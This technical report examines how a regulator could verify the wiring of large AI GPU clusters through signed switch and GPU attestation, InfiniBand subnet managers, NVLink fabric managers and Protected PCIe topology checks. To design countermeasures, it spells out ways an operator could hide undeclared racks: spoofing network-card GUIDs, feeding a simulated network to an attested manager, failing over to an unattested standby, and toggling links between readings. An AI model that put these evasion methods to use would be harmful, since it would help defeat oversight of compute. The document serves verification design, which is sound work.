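If every switch port in a cluster is in use, the operator cannot attach an undeclared server without unplugging something. Suppose it reassigns port 10 of leaf switch 3 from a declared GPU to an undeclared one. Leaf 3's statement could falsely list the old link, but the declared GPU's network card would report that its link was down, so the operator would have to falsify both statements. This check works only if the network cards also sign their statements.

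Idle ports are much weaker evidence. Suppose the operator declares 12 racks but installs all 16 leaves, as NVIDIA advises:

2,304 = 864 to GPUs + 1,152 to spines + 288 idle

Those 288 ports are enough for four more racks. An undeclared rack sends no statement, so no second record could contradict a leaf that falsely reported its ports as idle. Hiding a link to an undeclared device therefore takes only one false statement, compared with two for a link between declared devices. A verifier should ask operators to remove spare switches or let an inspector seal the unused ports, and should treat the remaining idle ports as the most likely place for a hidden link.

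Counting ports can also go wrong where a switch lets its operator split one port into several slower ones, so the verifier can add up port speeds instead. Each leaf has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 115.2 terabits per second, and the speeds of its live and idle ports should always add up to that total.

### One signer or many

A single management program could sign the whole topology. It already has a global view, so the verifier would receive one statement describing a single moment and check one signature. However, the same program would then write both records for every link, so the records would always agree and comparing them would no longer expose a false report.

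Management software may also discard the evidence a verifier needs most. BGP-LS lets a router withhold a link until both ends have reported it. This makes sense for routing, because a link that works in only one direction is useless, but it would remove the one-sided reports that should raise an alarm.

Alternatively, every device could sign its own view. *OSPF with Digital Signatures* (Murphy, Badger and Wellington, 1997) describes such a design for OSPF, a protocol in which each router sends a list of its links to all the others. Each router signs its list, and the signature stays attached as other routers pass the list on. If a list turns out to be false, the signature identifies the router that produced it. A trusted party certifies each router's key, role and the addresses it may advertise, and the other routers discard any list that goes beyond what the certificate allows. A verifier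 of AI clusters could similarly certify each switch as a leaf or spine with a stated number of ports.

Murphy and colleagues published their design as an experiment rather than a standard, but they had a working implementation. The overhead for a cluster would be modest. With the network cards included, the example cluster has 1,176 signers instead of one. If each record takes about 100 bytes, all 4,608 records come to less than half a megabyte.

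An operator can do this and keep its management program. Lopez and colleagues allow either a central controller or each device to hold the signing key, and they let another party add a countersignature without changing the original. The switches could sign their own lists, and the management program could collect and countersign them. The verifier would then know who had gathered the statements and could still check every switch separately. It could also find any statement the program had left out by checking against its own list of expected switches.

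Even when the verifier distrusts the operator, a centrally signed topology is still useful as a cheap source of the declaration in step 7.

### Links that change between readings

A nonce shows that a switch signed its statement after the verifier asked, but not what was connected an hour earlier. An operator could disable undeclared links when the request arrived, let the switch report accurately, and then enable them again. The time of last change in each link record would show that a port went down seconds before the reading.

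A more thorough remedy is to log every link event in the TPM. Whenever a port goes up or down, the switch would extend a register with a description of the event. At the next reading, the verifier would check the log against the register, as it does for boot software. An operator could clear the register by restarting the switch, but a quote from a current TPM also includes a counter of such resets. The log would be reliable only if the software reported the events accurately.

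The readings also have to be taken at the same time. Suppose a technician moves a server from leaf 3 to leaf 9 while the verifier is working through the switches. The server appears twice if the verifier reads leaf 3 before the move and leaf 9 after it, and not at all if it reads leaf 9 before the move and leaf 3 after it. An innocent repair could look like tampering, and an operator could use the time between readings to hide a server.

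The epoch field addresses this by marking which statements belong to the same round. A draft on "epoch markers", from the list that Potaroo copied, describes a dedicated system that sends the same marker to every device, so the devices do not need accurate clocks of their own. Another draft would let a verifier subscribe to a switch's attestation evidence and receive updates as they occur. Both methods could also be applied to link records, though neither draft mentions them.

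### What a competitor could learn

A complete topology statement is commercially sensitive because it would reveal the number of GPUs, the suppliers and software versions of the switches, and the speed of every link. Idle ports would hint at planned expansion, and successive statements would show how fast a company was growing. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) describes "coercive" uses of attestation, in which a malicious verifier extracts measurements, stable identifiers or supplier details that it would not otherwise have obtained.

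One remedy is to replace device identities with hashes. However, someone could recover an InfiniBand GUID, a 64-bit identifier, from a plain hash by guessing. The first 24 bits normally identify the maker, which leaves about 1.1 trillion possibilities for each maker, and a single modern GPU could try them all within hours. To prevent this, the witnesses would have to mix a secret random value into each hash. They would all need to use the same value so that the two ends of a link still matched.

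Even then, hashing protects the operator only against people who receive the records later, because the verifier has to check certificates, which contain serial numbers. Hashing also leaves the shape of the network visible, so anyone who saw 16 switches with 72 GPUs each could work out the size of the cluster.

The regulator would learn much less if a neutral verifier held the full statements and sent it only signed yes-or-no answers to agreed questions, such as whether the topology matches the declaration and whether every live port has an explanation. The IETF's attestation group is drafting a format for such results. The regulator would have to trust the verifier's work, so the operator could also deposit a hash of the full topology. If a dispute arose, an inspector could demand the records and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them.

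The parties would have to fix the questions in advance. A regulator free to ask whether a cluster had more than any given number of GPUs could find the exact size of a cluster of up to 2,048 GPUs with 11 questions, by halving the range each time.

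## InfiniBand subnet managers as signers

In every InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager finds each device, gives it an address and tells the switches how to forward traffic. A subnet, the part of a network that one manager controls, can hold up to 49,151 endpoints, according to *High-Performance Routing with Multipathing and Path Diversity in Ethernet and HPC Networks* (2020), so the 1,152 network cards in the example cluster fit easily into one. A single manager would then have a map of the whole scale-out network, which makes it the natural candidate for a single signer.

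A device also can't easily stay off this map, because a network card cannot exchange ordinary data across the subnet until a manager has given it an address and set up routes to it. If the operator connects an undeclared rack, some manager has to record it. But an outsider has reason to doubt the map, because the operator runs the manager, which builds the map from unsigned replies.

### How the manager builds its map

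When a manager first starts, no device has an address and the switches' forwarding tables are empty, as O'Reilly's *Scenario* explains. The manager therefore sends directed-route packets, which list the port to take at each switch along the way. Discovery then runs in a loop:

1. The manager requests node information from the nearest device. The reply gives the device's type (such as switch or network card), its GUID and its number of ports.
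2. The manager reads the state and speed of each port.
3. For each live port on a switch, it sends a new packet with that port added to the route. The device at the far end replies with its own node information, including the port on which the packet arrived.
4. The manager records the link. The near end comes from the route it chose, and the far end comes from the reply.
5. If the reply contains the GUID of a new switch, the manager repeats steps 2 to 4 from there. If the GUID is already on the map, it only adds the link.
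6. When no live port is left to follow, the manager gives each network card port and switch a local identifier, a 16-bit address.
7. It computes routes and writes them into the switches' forwarding tables.
8. It sweeps the network again at regular intervals to find changes.

A log posted in *Understanding Mellanox OpenSM config*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows one directed route as 0, 1, 4, 18, 27. The numbers after the initial zero mean that the packet leaves through port 1 of the manager's own server, port 4 of the first switch, port 18 of the second and port 27 of the third.

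The log comes from OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager. By default, OpenSM sweeps every 10 seconds, according to Oracle. Most of these are light sweeps, which only look for signs of change. A switch also alerts the manager when one of its ports goes up or down, and OpenSM responds with a heavy sweep, which rediscovers the whole subnet. In the forum log, a heavy sweep and the routing that followed took about an eighth of a second. The thread does not include the size of that network, but even a sweep ten times slower would leave an operator little time to move a server between readings.

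At the end of discovery, the manager holds the following data:

| Data | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| GUID, type and number of ports of each device | The device's reply |
| State and speed of each port | The device's reply |
| Links, with the port at each end | The manager's route and the far device's reply |
| Description of each device, often with a host name | Text that the device's owner can edit |
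| Addresses, routes and forwarding tables | The manager's own calculations |

Only the last row originates in the manager. The rest depends on devices reporting themselves correctly and on switches forwarding the packets as instructed.

Several tools export this information. The command-line program ibnetdiscover runs its own discovery and prints every device and link as text, according to its manual page, *ibnetdiscover(8)*. NVIDIA's UFM, which includes a subnet manager, shows the map in a web interface and lets users download it. Topograph, another NVIDIA tool, passes the map to the job scheduler. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Topology Provider*, Topograph runs ibnetdiscover from one server in each segment of the network and can add an identifier for each server's NVLink group.

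Topograph also has an offline mode, useful for testing, that builds the same kind of map from a saved ibnetdiscover file without any network. The file is unsigned, so an outsider who received the map could not tell whether it came from a real network or an edited file.

### Comparing the map with a plan

UFM can check a running cluster's topology at a set interval and report any devices or links that have appeared or disappeared. The report is unsigned data that lists each added device's GUID, name and type, as the example in NVIDIA's *Topology Compare REST API* shows.

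According to NVIDIA's *Topology Compare Tab*, UFM by default uses the topology it finds at start-up, not the operator's plan, as the master copy for later comparisons. NVIDIA's *Topology Compare* (2026) describes a setting under which a topology that stays stable for long enough can become the new master. An undeclared rack that was there from the beginning would therefore never appear as a difference, and one added later would stop appearing once the master was updated. These defaults suit an engineer looking for broken cables, but an outside verifier would have to supply its own reference topology.

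For the 800-gigabit switches in the example cluster, NVIDIA directs operators to a different tool, because UFM's comparison so far supports only the previous generation. NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* explains that the operator installs a small program on each managed switch. The program looks for the switch's neighbours, compares them with the plan and reports back about every ten minutes. It uses the separate management network and works even if no subnet manager is running.

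This is the closest existing feature to having each switch report its own neighbours. However, the operator installs these programs after the switch has started, so the TPM registers described in NVIDIA's documentation would not cover them.

The planned file also has weaknesses as a declaration. It identifies servers and ports by name, and NVIDIA's *Creating a Topology File* warns that the names Linux gives to network ports can change with a new kernel version or different firmware settings. NVIDIA tells operators to archive a SHA-256 hash of the file. A regulator that received this hash at the start could detect later edits, but could not tell from it whether the plan was accurate.

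### Enforcing the plan

UFM can also enforce a plan by means of a static topology file. Each line names a switch, one of its ports, the neighbour, the neighbour's port and type, and whether the link should be active. For the link between leaf 3 and spine 1 from the previous section, the line would read:

leaf 3's GUID, 75, spine 1's GUID, 21, Switch, Active

The line lists the same two devices and two ports as a link record. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, each link between switches appears twice, once from each end, and each link to another device appears once. The example cluster would therefore need 3,456 lines, one for each switch port that carries data.

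The manager discovers the network as usual and checks each reply against the file. According to NVIDIA's security guide, it should alert UFM about any device that is not in the file and leave that device unconfigured. Oracle uses this feature in the InfiniBand clusters of GB200 racks that it rents out, and reports that the manager immediately disables any link that does not match the file. Oracle's manufacturing teams record the GUID of every switch and server while testing racks in the factory, and its software combines those records with the planned cabling to write the file.

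A file of this kind has an advantage over a list of neighbours for an outside verifier, who can agree on the file with the operator in advance and store its hash. If an attested manager measured the file before loading it and could not run without it, one hash would show that the manager was configuring only declared devices. The operator and verifier would have to agree on a new file after every wiring change, which could happen often in a large cluster.

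Where the file comes from also matters. The runbook includes a command that generates it from the live network, which saves work but approves everything already connected. Oracle's factory records are better evidence, but they still come from the operator. A regulator would want such records from the company that built the racks.

Operators can also restrict which managers may run the subnet. Only one manager is active at a time. When several are present, the one with the highest priority setting takes over, with ties going to the lower GUID. An operator can give the active manager a list of allowed GUIDs, so that it ignores takeover requests from any other manager. The operator can also set a secret value, the SM_Key, that a manager must present before control passes to it.

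### What the keys protect

InfiniBand's keys are secret numbers that serve as access tokens. NVIDIA's security guide states that they play no part in cryptographic operations. The sender includes the key in its packet, and the receiver drops the packet if the value is wrong. The protections that bear most directly on the manager are:

- **Management key.** A device accepts changes to its settings only from packets that contain this key. UFM can set a different one for each device, and Oracle generates new ones every day.
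- **Administration key.** The manager's companion service, the subnet administrator, answers questions about the subnet. It requires this key for sensitive requests, which at Oracle include requests for GUIDs.
- **Firewall on management packets.** The firmware in a network card stops its server from sending the packets that a subnet manager uses. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before it hands a server to a customer.

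Setting all of this up by hand takes hours or days, and NVIDIA found that customers were not using many of the features. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced security profiles in UFM that apply the settings in one step. The General profile is a basic configuration for a network with one user. The Bare Metal Cloud profile separates customers who rent whole servers by assigning their ports to different partitions, which are groups of ports that can communicate with one another. The Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile adds the full set of management keys, access control by GUID and rate limits on management packets.

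NVIDIA's announcement describes customers in these clouds as "cryptographically and logically separated". The word "cryptographically" seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's own guide, since the separation relies on hardware comparing plain numbers.

UFM can also produce a security report with a health score. According to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*, the checks cover the manager's configuration files and the partition settings. A verifier might find the report useful as a checklist, but like UFM's other outputs, it comes from the operator's software.

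These protections are designed for a cloud company whose customers fully control their rented servers and might attack one another. They protect the subnet manager from the servers. A regulator instead needs protection from the manager's administrator, who chooses the profile, holds the keys and can change the list of allowed managers.

### Whether GUIDs are hard to fake

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* states that every device and port has a hard-coded GUID, "making spoofing nearly impossible". If this were true, an outsider could at least rely on the GUIDs in the subnet manager's map.

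NVIDIA's own security guide contradicts it. Devices store their GUIDs in flash memory and report them at the manager's request, the guide explains, and an untrusted network card could report a false one. Such a card could also report the wrong device type. If it identified itself as a switch, the map could show a network behind it that does not exist. Oracle also found in practice that someone with administrator rights on a server can change the GUID of its network card.

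The manager does check for duplicate GUIDs. If two devices report the same one, it isolates both, and Oracle points out that this also cuts off the legitimate owner. Oracle's solution is a static topology file, which lets the manager disable only the port where the GUID should not be.

Neither defence works against the operator, who could unplug a declared GPU's network card, copy the card's GUID to an undeclared card and plug that card into the same port. The GUID would still appear only once, at the port listed in the topology file, so both checks would pass. "Nearly impossible" may be a fair description for an ordinary user without administrator rights, but it is wrong for a customer who rents a whole server without further protections, and more so for the owner of the building.

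Even an unchangeable GUID would not prove a device's identity, because another device could report the same GUID and the subnet manager's protocol does not require a signature.

The management keys do not fill this gap. A switch can accept a packet with the right key as coming from its manager, but an outsider can't, because the operator also has the key and could have written the packet.

### What the manager would need to become a signer

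A signature on the subnet manager's output would be weak evidence of the topology while the operator controls the machine it runs on, because the operator could falsify the map. The same is true of any management program.

The first is to change the program. linux-rdma's *OpenSM README* describes OpenSM as the software that initialises InfiniBand hardware. OpenSM's source code is public, and an operator could edit it to assign addresses to all 16 racks in the example cluster but export only 12. Attestation can detect this change. Because the code is public, the verifier can inspect the program, build it and calculate the reference value without relying on the supplier.

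The second is to run the genuine program on false input. Developers can already simulate an InfiniBand network with ibsim, which exchanges management packets with the manager, according to a Fedora mailing list post. openSUSE's *InfiniBand fabric simulator for management* lists it for use with OpenSM. An unmodified OpenSM could therefore discover a cluster that does not exist and sign an accurate account of what it found. An operator with 16 racks could also hide four of them by connecting the attested manager to a simulation of 12 while another manager ran the real network.

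To rule out false input, the verifier needs evidence from the real switches. Forwarding tables would be a better test than the management keys set by the attested manager. The manager sends those keys unencrypted, so the operator could copy them to the real switches, and checking for them would not be enough. In the example, the attested manager would calculate routes to 888 destinations (864 network cards and 24 switches), but the real switches would need routes to 1,176 to serve all 16 racks. If each switch signed a hash of its forwarding table, the hashes would not match those of the tables the manager calculated. Switches do not sign this hash today, but adding one per switch would be a smaller change than adding a signed list of neighbours.

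Signing also has to keep working after a failover, when a standby manager takes over. UFM usually runs on a pair of servers, and an administrator can move control from one to the other with a single command, according to NVIDIA's *Running UFM Server Software*. Each manager should have its own signing key, and the verifier should have certificates for both. Otherwise an operator could attest the main manager, switch to an unattested standby and make changes through it. Each manager would also have to report when it gained and lost control, so that the verifier could look for gaps.

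Even a subnet manager that works correctly may map only part of a cluster. OpenSM connects to one InfiniBand port on its server and ignores devices reached through the server's other ports, as SUSE's *Configuring a Subnet Manager* explains. If an operator divided the example cluster into two subnets of eight racks, each manager would correctly report half of it, but routers or servers with a card in each subnet could still connect the halves. A verifier would need to know how many subnets there are, which no single manager can report.

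### Three places to run it

**In a confidential virtual machine.** Some server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory and sign a measurement of the software that started inside it. If the subnet manager ran in one, the operator could not edit the program or read its signing key, even with full control of the server. This option would disrupt the operator's routine least, because the manager would still run on an ordinary server and could have a standby. But the server would still deliver every management packet, so the operator could supply the manager with packets from a simulation. Attesting the server's network card would help, but the operator could still connect a genuine card to fake equipment.

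The subnet manager could run on an attested switch. InfiniBand switches usually come with a manager in their firmware, although SUSE warns that it may be outdated or have limited control. Because the manager and the first switch would be the same device, an operator faking the topology would have to simulate the network beyond that switch's physical ports, which is harder than feeding packets to a program on a server. As with the cable-checking program, the measurements would need to cover the manager as well as the kernel.

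The operator would also lose some functions under this option. UFM will not run in its normal mode while another manager is active. It can run beside one in Monitoring mode, but without automatic partitioning, traffic-aware routing or central device control. A cloud provider that relies on UFM to separate its customers would probably refuse.

A verifier could run a second, read-only manager by plugging its own server with UFM into the network. In Monitoring mode, UFM discovers the network every 60 seconds by default while another manager stays in charge. The server would not need attestation, because the verifier would already control its software. It could connect through the management port that NVIDIA provides for UFM on each switch in the example cluster.

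Management keys make it harder for a verifier to read the network map. Devices have four protection levels, and at levels 2 and 3 they answer no requests without the key. NVIDIA's runbook recommends level 2 for clusters with several customers. The verifier would then need every device's key, and few operators would hand these over because the same keys would let it reconfigure the network. At level 1, devices answer read requests without a key but still refuse changes and do not reveal the key. An operator could choose level 1 and use the card firewall to block every server except the verifier's. The verifier could then read the map without being able to change the network, and ordinary customers could not read it.

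A verifier's own server could still receive simulated replies, but an on-site inspector can test for this by unplugging a cable from a rack they choose and checking that the right link disappears from the map at the next sweep. To pass repeatedly with simulated replies, the operator would have to copy every physical change into the simulation within about a minute. The test can't find equipment that the inspector never sees, such as racks in another room.

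| Where the manager runs | Protection against an edited program | Protection against false input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's server, as today | None | None | None |
| Confidential virtual machine | Strong | Weak | New software for signing and attestation |
| Attested switch | Strong, if measurements cover the manager | Moderate | Loss of UFM's management functions |
| Verifier's read-only server | Strong, because the verifier controls it | Moderate, with inspections | Outside equipment on the operator's network |

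Of the three options, only the verifier's read-only server could work with existing products with little more than changes to settings. But it gives the regulator the complete map, including all its commercial information, unless a neutral party runs the server. The confidential virtual machine would become the better choice if switches signed their own lists of neighbours or forwarding tables, because the verifier could then check the manager's input without placing equipment on site.

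## NVLink switch trays and fabric manager software

The subnet manager's map extends only as far as each server's network cards. Behind the cards, GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which has its own switches and management programs. The example cluster has 20,736 NVLink links and 2,304 links in its scale-out network. NVIDIA makes the devices at both ends of every NVLink connection, and on an older type of server, NVIDIA already uses signed reports to check how these devices are connected.

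### How 72 GPUs share 18 switch chips

Each GPU connects once to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single chip, by 18 parallel routes. NVIDIA gives the rack's total bandwidth as 130 terabytes per second, or 1.8 terabytes per second for each of its 72 GPUs.

Each switch chip has 72 NVLink ports, so the 72 GPUs fill it completely:

18 chips × 72 ports = 1,296 ports = 72 GPUs × 18 links

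This makes the port count much stronger evidence than it is for InfiniBand, where idle ports are normal. A 73rd GPU could join only if the operator disconnected a declared one.

### What the management software knows

Two programs run the network. The NVLink subnet manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand software, finds the switch chips and programs their forwarding tables. The fabric manager registers each GPU that joins and controls which GPUs may exchange data. In a GB200 rack, both programs normally run on one of the nine switch trays.

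| Data | Example from one rack | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identities and positions | 72 identifiers, each with a tray and slot | Comparison with the declared list |
| Links and their state | 1,296 links, two of them down | Finding missing links |
| Partitions | Two groups of 36 GPUs | Learning which GPUs can currently work together |
| Faults | A link with a rising error count | Separating repairs from tampering |

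Partitions limit which GPUs may communicate over NVLink, much as they do for ports on InfiniBand. An operator can split a 72-GPU rack into two groups of 36 and merge them again the same day without recabling, and the link list would not change. A verifier enforcing a limit on cluster size should therefore count all 72 GPUs as connected, whatever the current partition settings.

The operator administers both programs and could edit them or their output, as with the InfiniBand subnet manager. Both run on a switch tray with its own roots of trust, which is better than running on an ordinary server, but the tray's TPM measurements stop at the early boot software and so would not reveal an altered fabric manager.

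### What a switch tray signs

Each GB200 switch tray can produce six signed reports. Five come from roots of trust that use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which one component asks another for certificates and signed measurements. The sixth is a TPM quote. NVIDIA lists what each signature covers:

| Signer | Signed content |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller (BMC) | The controller's firmware |
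| Root of trust for the main processor | The processor's boot firmware |
| Root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The FPGA's configuration |
| Root of trust for the first NVLink switch chip | The switch chip's firmware |
| Root of trust for the second NVLink switch chip | The switch chip's firmware |
| TPM | The boot loaders of NVOS and firmware settings |

The BMC is a small separate computer for remote maintenance. All six signers hash with SHA-384 and sign with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. Both are widely used standards, and the cryptography is probably the part of the system least likely to fail.

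Each SPDM signer is a separate chip that guards two flash memories holding copies of a component's firmware. It signs hashes of both copies and of its own firmware, but not a list of links. A switch chip's root of trust would therefore produce the same report whether the switch chip had 72 GPUs attached or none. To add a link list, NVIDIA would have to give the root of trust a reliable way to read the switch chip's ports.

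NVIDIA's reference values would not help a verifier check such a list, because they leave out anything specific to one device, such as a serial number.

The next generation of switches may be better placed to attest to their connections, because a signer inside the switch chip could have direct access to its port state. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip itself among the devices that support SPDM attestation. However, NVIDIA's stated purpose is still to check the device's hardware and software, not its connections.

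### Collecting the reports

A verifier can collect the five SPDM reports through the BMC, which has its own Ethernet port and supports Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The procedure is:

1. The verifier logs in and asks for the list of components that can attest. The BMC returns five names.
2. It downloads each component's certificate chain. The chain in slot 0 leads back to NVIDIA.
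3. It sends each component a request containing a nonce, the slot number and a code that asks for all measurements.
4. The BMC starts a task to gather the measurements, and the verifier checks the task's status until it finishes.
5. The verifier downloads the signed result and checks it against NVIDIA's reference values.

The other route is NVUE, the command-line and web interface of NVOS. It provides the same five reports and is the only remote route to the TPM quote, which the BMC cannot supply. In NVUE, the nonce is optional for SPDM reports, and the BMC generates one if the caller omits it. A verifier should therefore always supply its own nonce to rule out a replayed report.

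Both routes require a login, so the operator has to cooperate. The operator also controls the network between the verifier and the tray, so it could forward a request meant for one tray to a genuine tray elsewhere, and the signatures would still be valid. If the verifier queried all 144 trays in the example cluster, it would notice any certificate that appeared twice. It could then count 288 switch chips with genuine roots of trust and approved firmware, but the reports would not show which chips shared a rack or which GPUs they served.

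### Protected PCIe and its topology check

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode does check connections between attested devices. PCIe connects a server's main processor to its GPUs. The mode is for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four NVLink switch chips. These GPUs are from the Hopper generation, which preceded the GPUs in the example cluster.

The mode is for customers who rent a server and do not trust the company that runs it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which takes control of all eight GPUs and all four switches. A program called the PPCIE Verifier then checks the devices. The sequence in NVIDIA's *Architecture* comes down to this:

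1. The program counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects a signed report from each GPU, or loads the reports from a file, and verifies them.
3. If every GPU passes, it does the same for the switches.
4. If every switch passes, it checks the topology.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready to accept work and prints the results.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes the output of a successful run. The program finds eight GPUs and four switches, generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and reports success at each of five stages, ending with "Topology checks". The policy files that define success are built in, and users cannot change them.

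### Which identifiers the reports contain

The topology check relies on a number that NVIDIA calls a PDI, which identifies a GPU or a switch. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an H100's signed report has two parts: 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values, and a block of additional data. The code that reads this block in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository of attestation tools, extracts a list of switch PDIs.

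A GPU can already sign a list of its neighbours. The list is in the same report as the firmware hashes, under the same signature, but the verifier does not check the list against a reference value. A signed topology statement could work the same way.

After checking a report, NVIDIA's software writes its findings as a set of claims. Version 3.0 of the claims includes three that concern topology, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*:

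| Report | Identifiers in the claims |
|---|---|
| GPU | PDIs of the switches it connects to |
| Switch | Its own PDI |
| Switch | PDIs of the GPUs it connects to |

All three are optional, and version 2.0 has none of them. A regulator that received only version 2.0 claims could not repeat the topology check.

NVIDIA's description of the program's design states that the check confirms the devices are connected "in the expected configuration", without giving the rule. The identifiers are enough for the following comparison. Let Sᵢ be the set of switches that GPU i reports, T the set of PDIs that the switches report for themselves, and Gⱼ the set of GPUs that switch j reports. In a correctly wired server, every GPU connects to all four switches, so:

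S₁ = S₂ = … = S₈ = T, with 4 members

G₁ = G₂ = G₃ = G₄, with 8 members

If an operator submits reports from seven GPUs in one server and one GPU in another, all eight signatures are valid, but the eighth GPU lists a different set of four switches, which does not match T. Reports from a GB200 switch tray offer no comparable protection against mixing evidence from different places.

The claims do not include a GPU's own PDI. A verifier working from the claims could confirm that the switches list eight GPUs, but could not match each entry to a particular GPU report unless the GPUs also signed their own PDIs. The claims also list each identifier only once, so they do not show how many of an H100's 18 links go to each switch. The program is public, so a regulator could inspect NVIDIA's exact rule and write a stricter one.

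### What the check proves

A successful comparison would show that eight genuine GPUs and four genuine switches, all with approved firmware, reported one another as neighbours. If the switches' neighbour lists are complete, it would also show that no ninth GPU is attached to those switches.

Those links would be hard to fake because in these servers they run through a circuit board, not through cables that a technician can move. Spying on them would probably require modifying the board and obtaining an analyser for a proprietary protocol, according to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. That is a practical obstacle for most attackers, but a weaker guarantee than a signature.

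The check covers one server. NVIDIA (2025) supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches, all assigned to one virtual machine. If all 144 servers in a cluster of 1,152 such GPUs passed, the verifier would still have no evidence of whether they formed one cluster or 144 separate machines.

Protected PCIe also does not suit large clusters because it does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Training across many servers relies heavily on that feature, so the clusters a regulator would most like to check are the least likely to use Protected PCIe.

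The claims cover only links between GPUs and switches. A connection between switches in different servers would not appear in them and would need its own link record.

The remaining difficulty is that the mode is meant to protect the customer inside the virtual machine, who runs the program to get an honest answer. A regulator checking a developer that owns its cluster would distrust both the host and the virtual machine. The printed results would be weak evidence, because the operator could print anything. The regulator would need the signed reports themselves, made with nonces it had chosen. Since the program can load reports from a file, the regulator could run its own copy on files the operator sent.

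The final step would not stop such an operator either. The driver refuses to run work on the GPUs until someone marks them as ready, but NVIDIA's release notes explain that users can do this by hand as well as through the attestation software. An operator could therefore skip the check and start work.

A failed check can have an innocent cause. An earlier firmware version for these servers made a GPU or switch more likely to drop off the PCIe bus when the server was power-cycled. The server would then have too few devices until someone restarted it.

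Outsiders also have limited means of finding out how the devices fill in their lists. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100's security features, found that most of the relevant firmware is closed and that NVIDIA does not publish detailed specifications. It would matter to a verifier whether a GPU checks a switch's identity cryptographically before listing it or simply records the number that arrives over the link, because a copied number would pass in the second case.

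### Why encryption reduces the need to trust switches

Protected PCIe checks the switches because it has to trust them. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the PPCIE Verifier explains that the switches are outside the trusted area in the company's ordinary design for confidential computing on several GPUs. In that design, the sending GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and the receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts it, which slows down some work. Protected PCIe avoids this slowdown by sending data over NVLink unencrypted, so a compromised switch could read or alter it.

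The example cluster uses Blackwell GPUs, which have encryption hardware built into NVLink. NVIDIA states that this hardware protects the confidentiality and integrity of the data. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at or near link speed.

The software arrived later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited confidential virtual machines on Blackwell to one GPU each. A user in the same thread later confirmed that encryption worked across all eight GPUs of a B200 server. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300.

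That article claims 98% of normal performance. In NVIDIA's own tests of a large language model on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of text length and load, with an average drop of about 4%. These tests only covered running a finished model. Training moves far more data between GPUs, so the slowdown could be different.

Support for eight GPUs does not cover a 72-GPU rack, and NVIDIA claims protection at that scale only from the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72. Vera Rubin's NVLink connections run at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice the speed of the GB300's, according to figures VentureBeat published.

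| System | GPU-to-GPU traffic | Must the user trust the switches with data? | GPUs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted | Yes | 8 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | Encrypted by NVLink hardware | No | 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | No | 72 |

This is good for customers but may leave a regulator with less evidence. If a switch can neither read nor alter the data, customers have little reason to attest it, and NVIDIA has little commercial reason to make it sign a list of its neighbours. A malicious switch could still drop traffic, but confidential computing does not guarantee against that.

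NVIDIA's software setup shows signs of this change. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the PPCIE Verifier requires the customer to have all four switches and an installed fabric manager. A reply in another forum thread, *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, explains that the GPU generation determines whether the fabric manager runs on the host or inside the virtual machine. Once the GPUs encrypt their traffic, the company that owns the server can safely run the fabric manager itself, which would give a regulator one more operator-controlled program to distrust.

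### What the GPUs could report instead

The GPUs in a 72-GPU rack might supply enough evidence, without the switches, to show that no undeclared GPU shares their NVLink network. Suppose each GPU signs a list of the switch chips it connects to, as an H100 can. A GPU with 18 links that lists 18 different chips must have exactly one link to each. If all 72 GPUs list the same 18 chips, each chip has 72 links to declared GPUs. Each chip has only 72 ports, so none is left for an undeclared GPU.

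This argument assumes that the GPUs fill in the list, which NVIDIA's claims leave optional, and that nobody has built a fake switch that copies a genuine PDI. It also works only when the rack is full. With 70 declared GPUs, the GPUs' reports could not account for two ports on each switch chip.

Encryption could provide another kind of evidence. Gu, Stephen and colleagues expected multi-GPU confidential computing to need a separate key for every pair of GPUs. A rack of 72 GPUs would need 2,556 keys, with each GPU holding 71. If a GPU signed a list of the devices it shared keys with, the list would show which GPUs it could work with over encrypted links, however the operator had cabled them. NVIDIA has published little about how Blackwell distributes its keys, so it is unclear how easily a GPU could produce such a list.

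The verifier would also need to know that the GPU could not send unencrypted data to anyone else. The signed reports help a little with this. In the nvtrust code, the block of data that holds the switch PDIs can also contain a flag for the GPU's mode: one GPU per virtual machine, several GPUs with secure connections, or Protected PCIe. The code rejects a group of GPUs that mixes the first two modes. Google Cloud separates attestation evidence into the same three types. The flag identifies the mode but not the other GPUs in the group.

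Operators who encrypt might not check attestation reports at all. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research company IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing but 84% had difficulty validating attestation. A regulator could not assume that an encrypted cluster had a working system for collecting and checking evidence.

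### UALink

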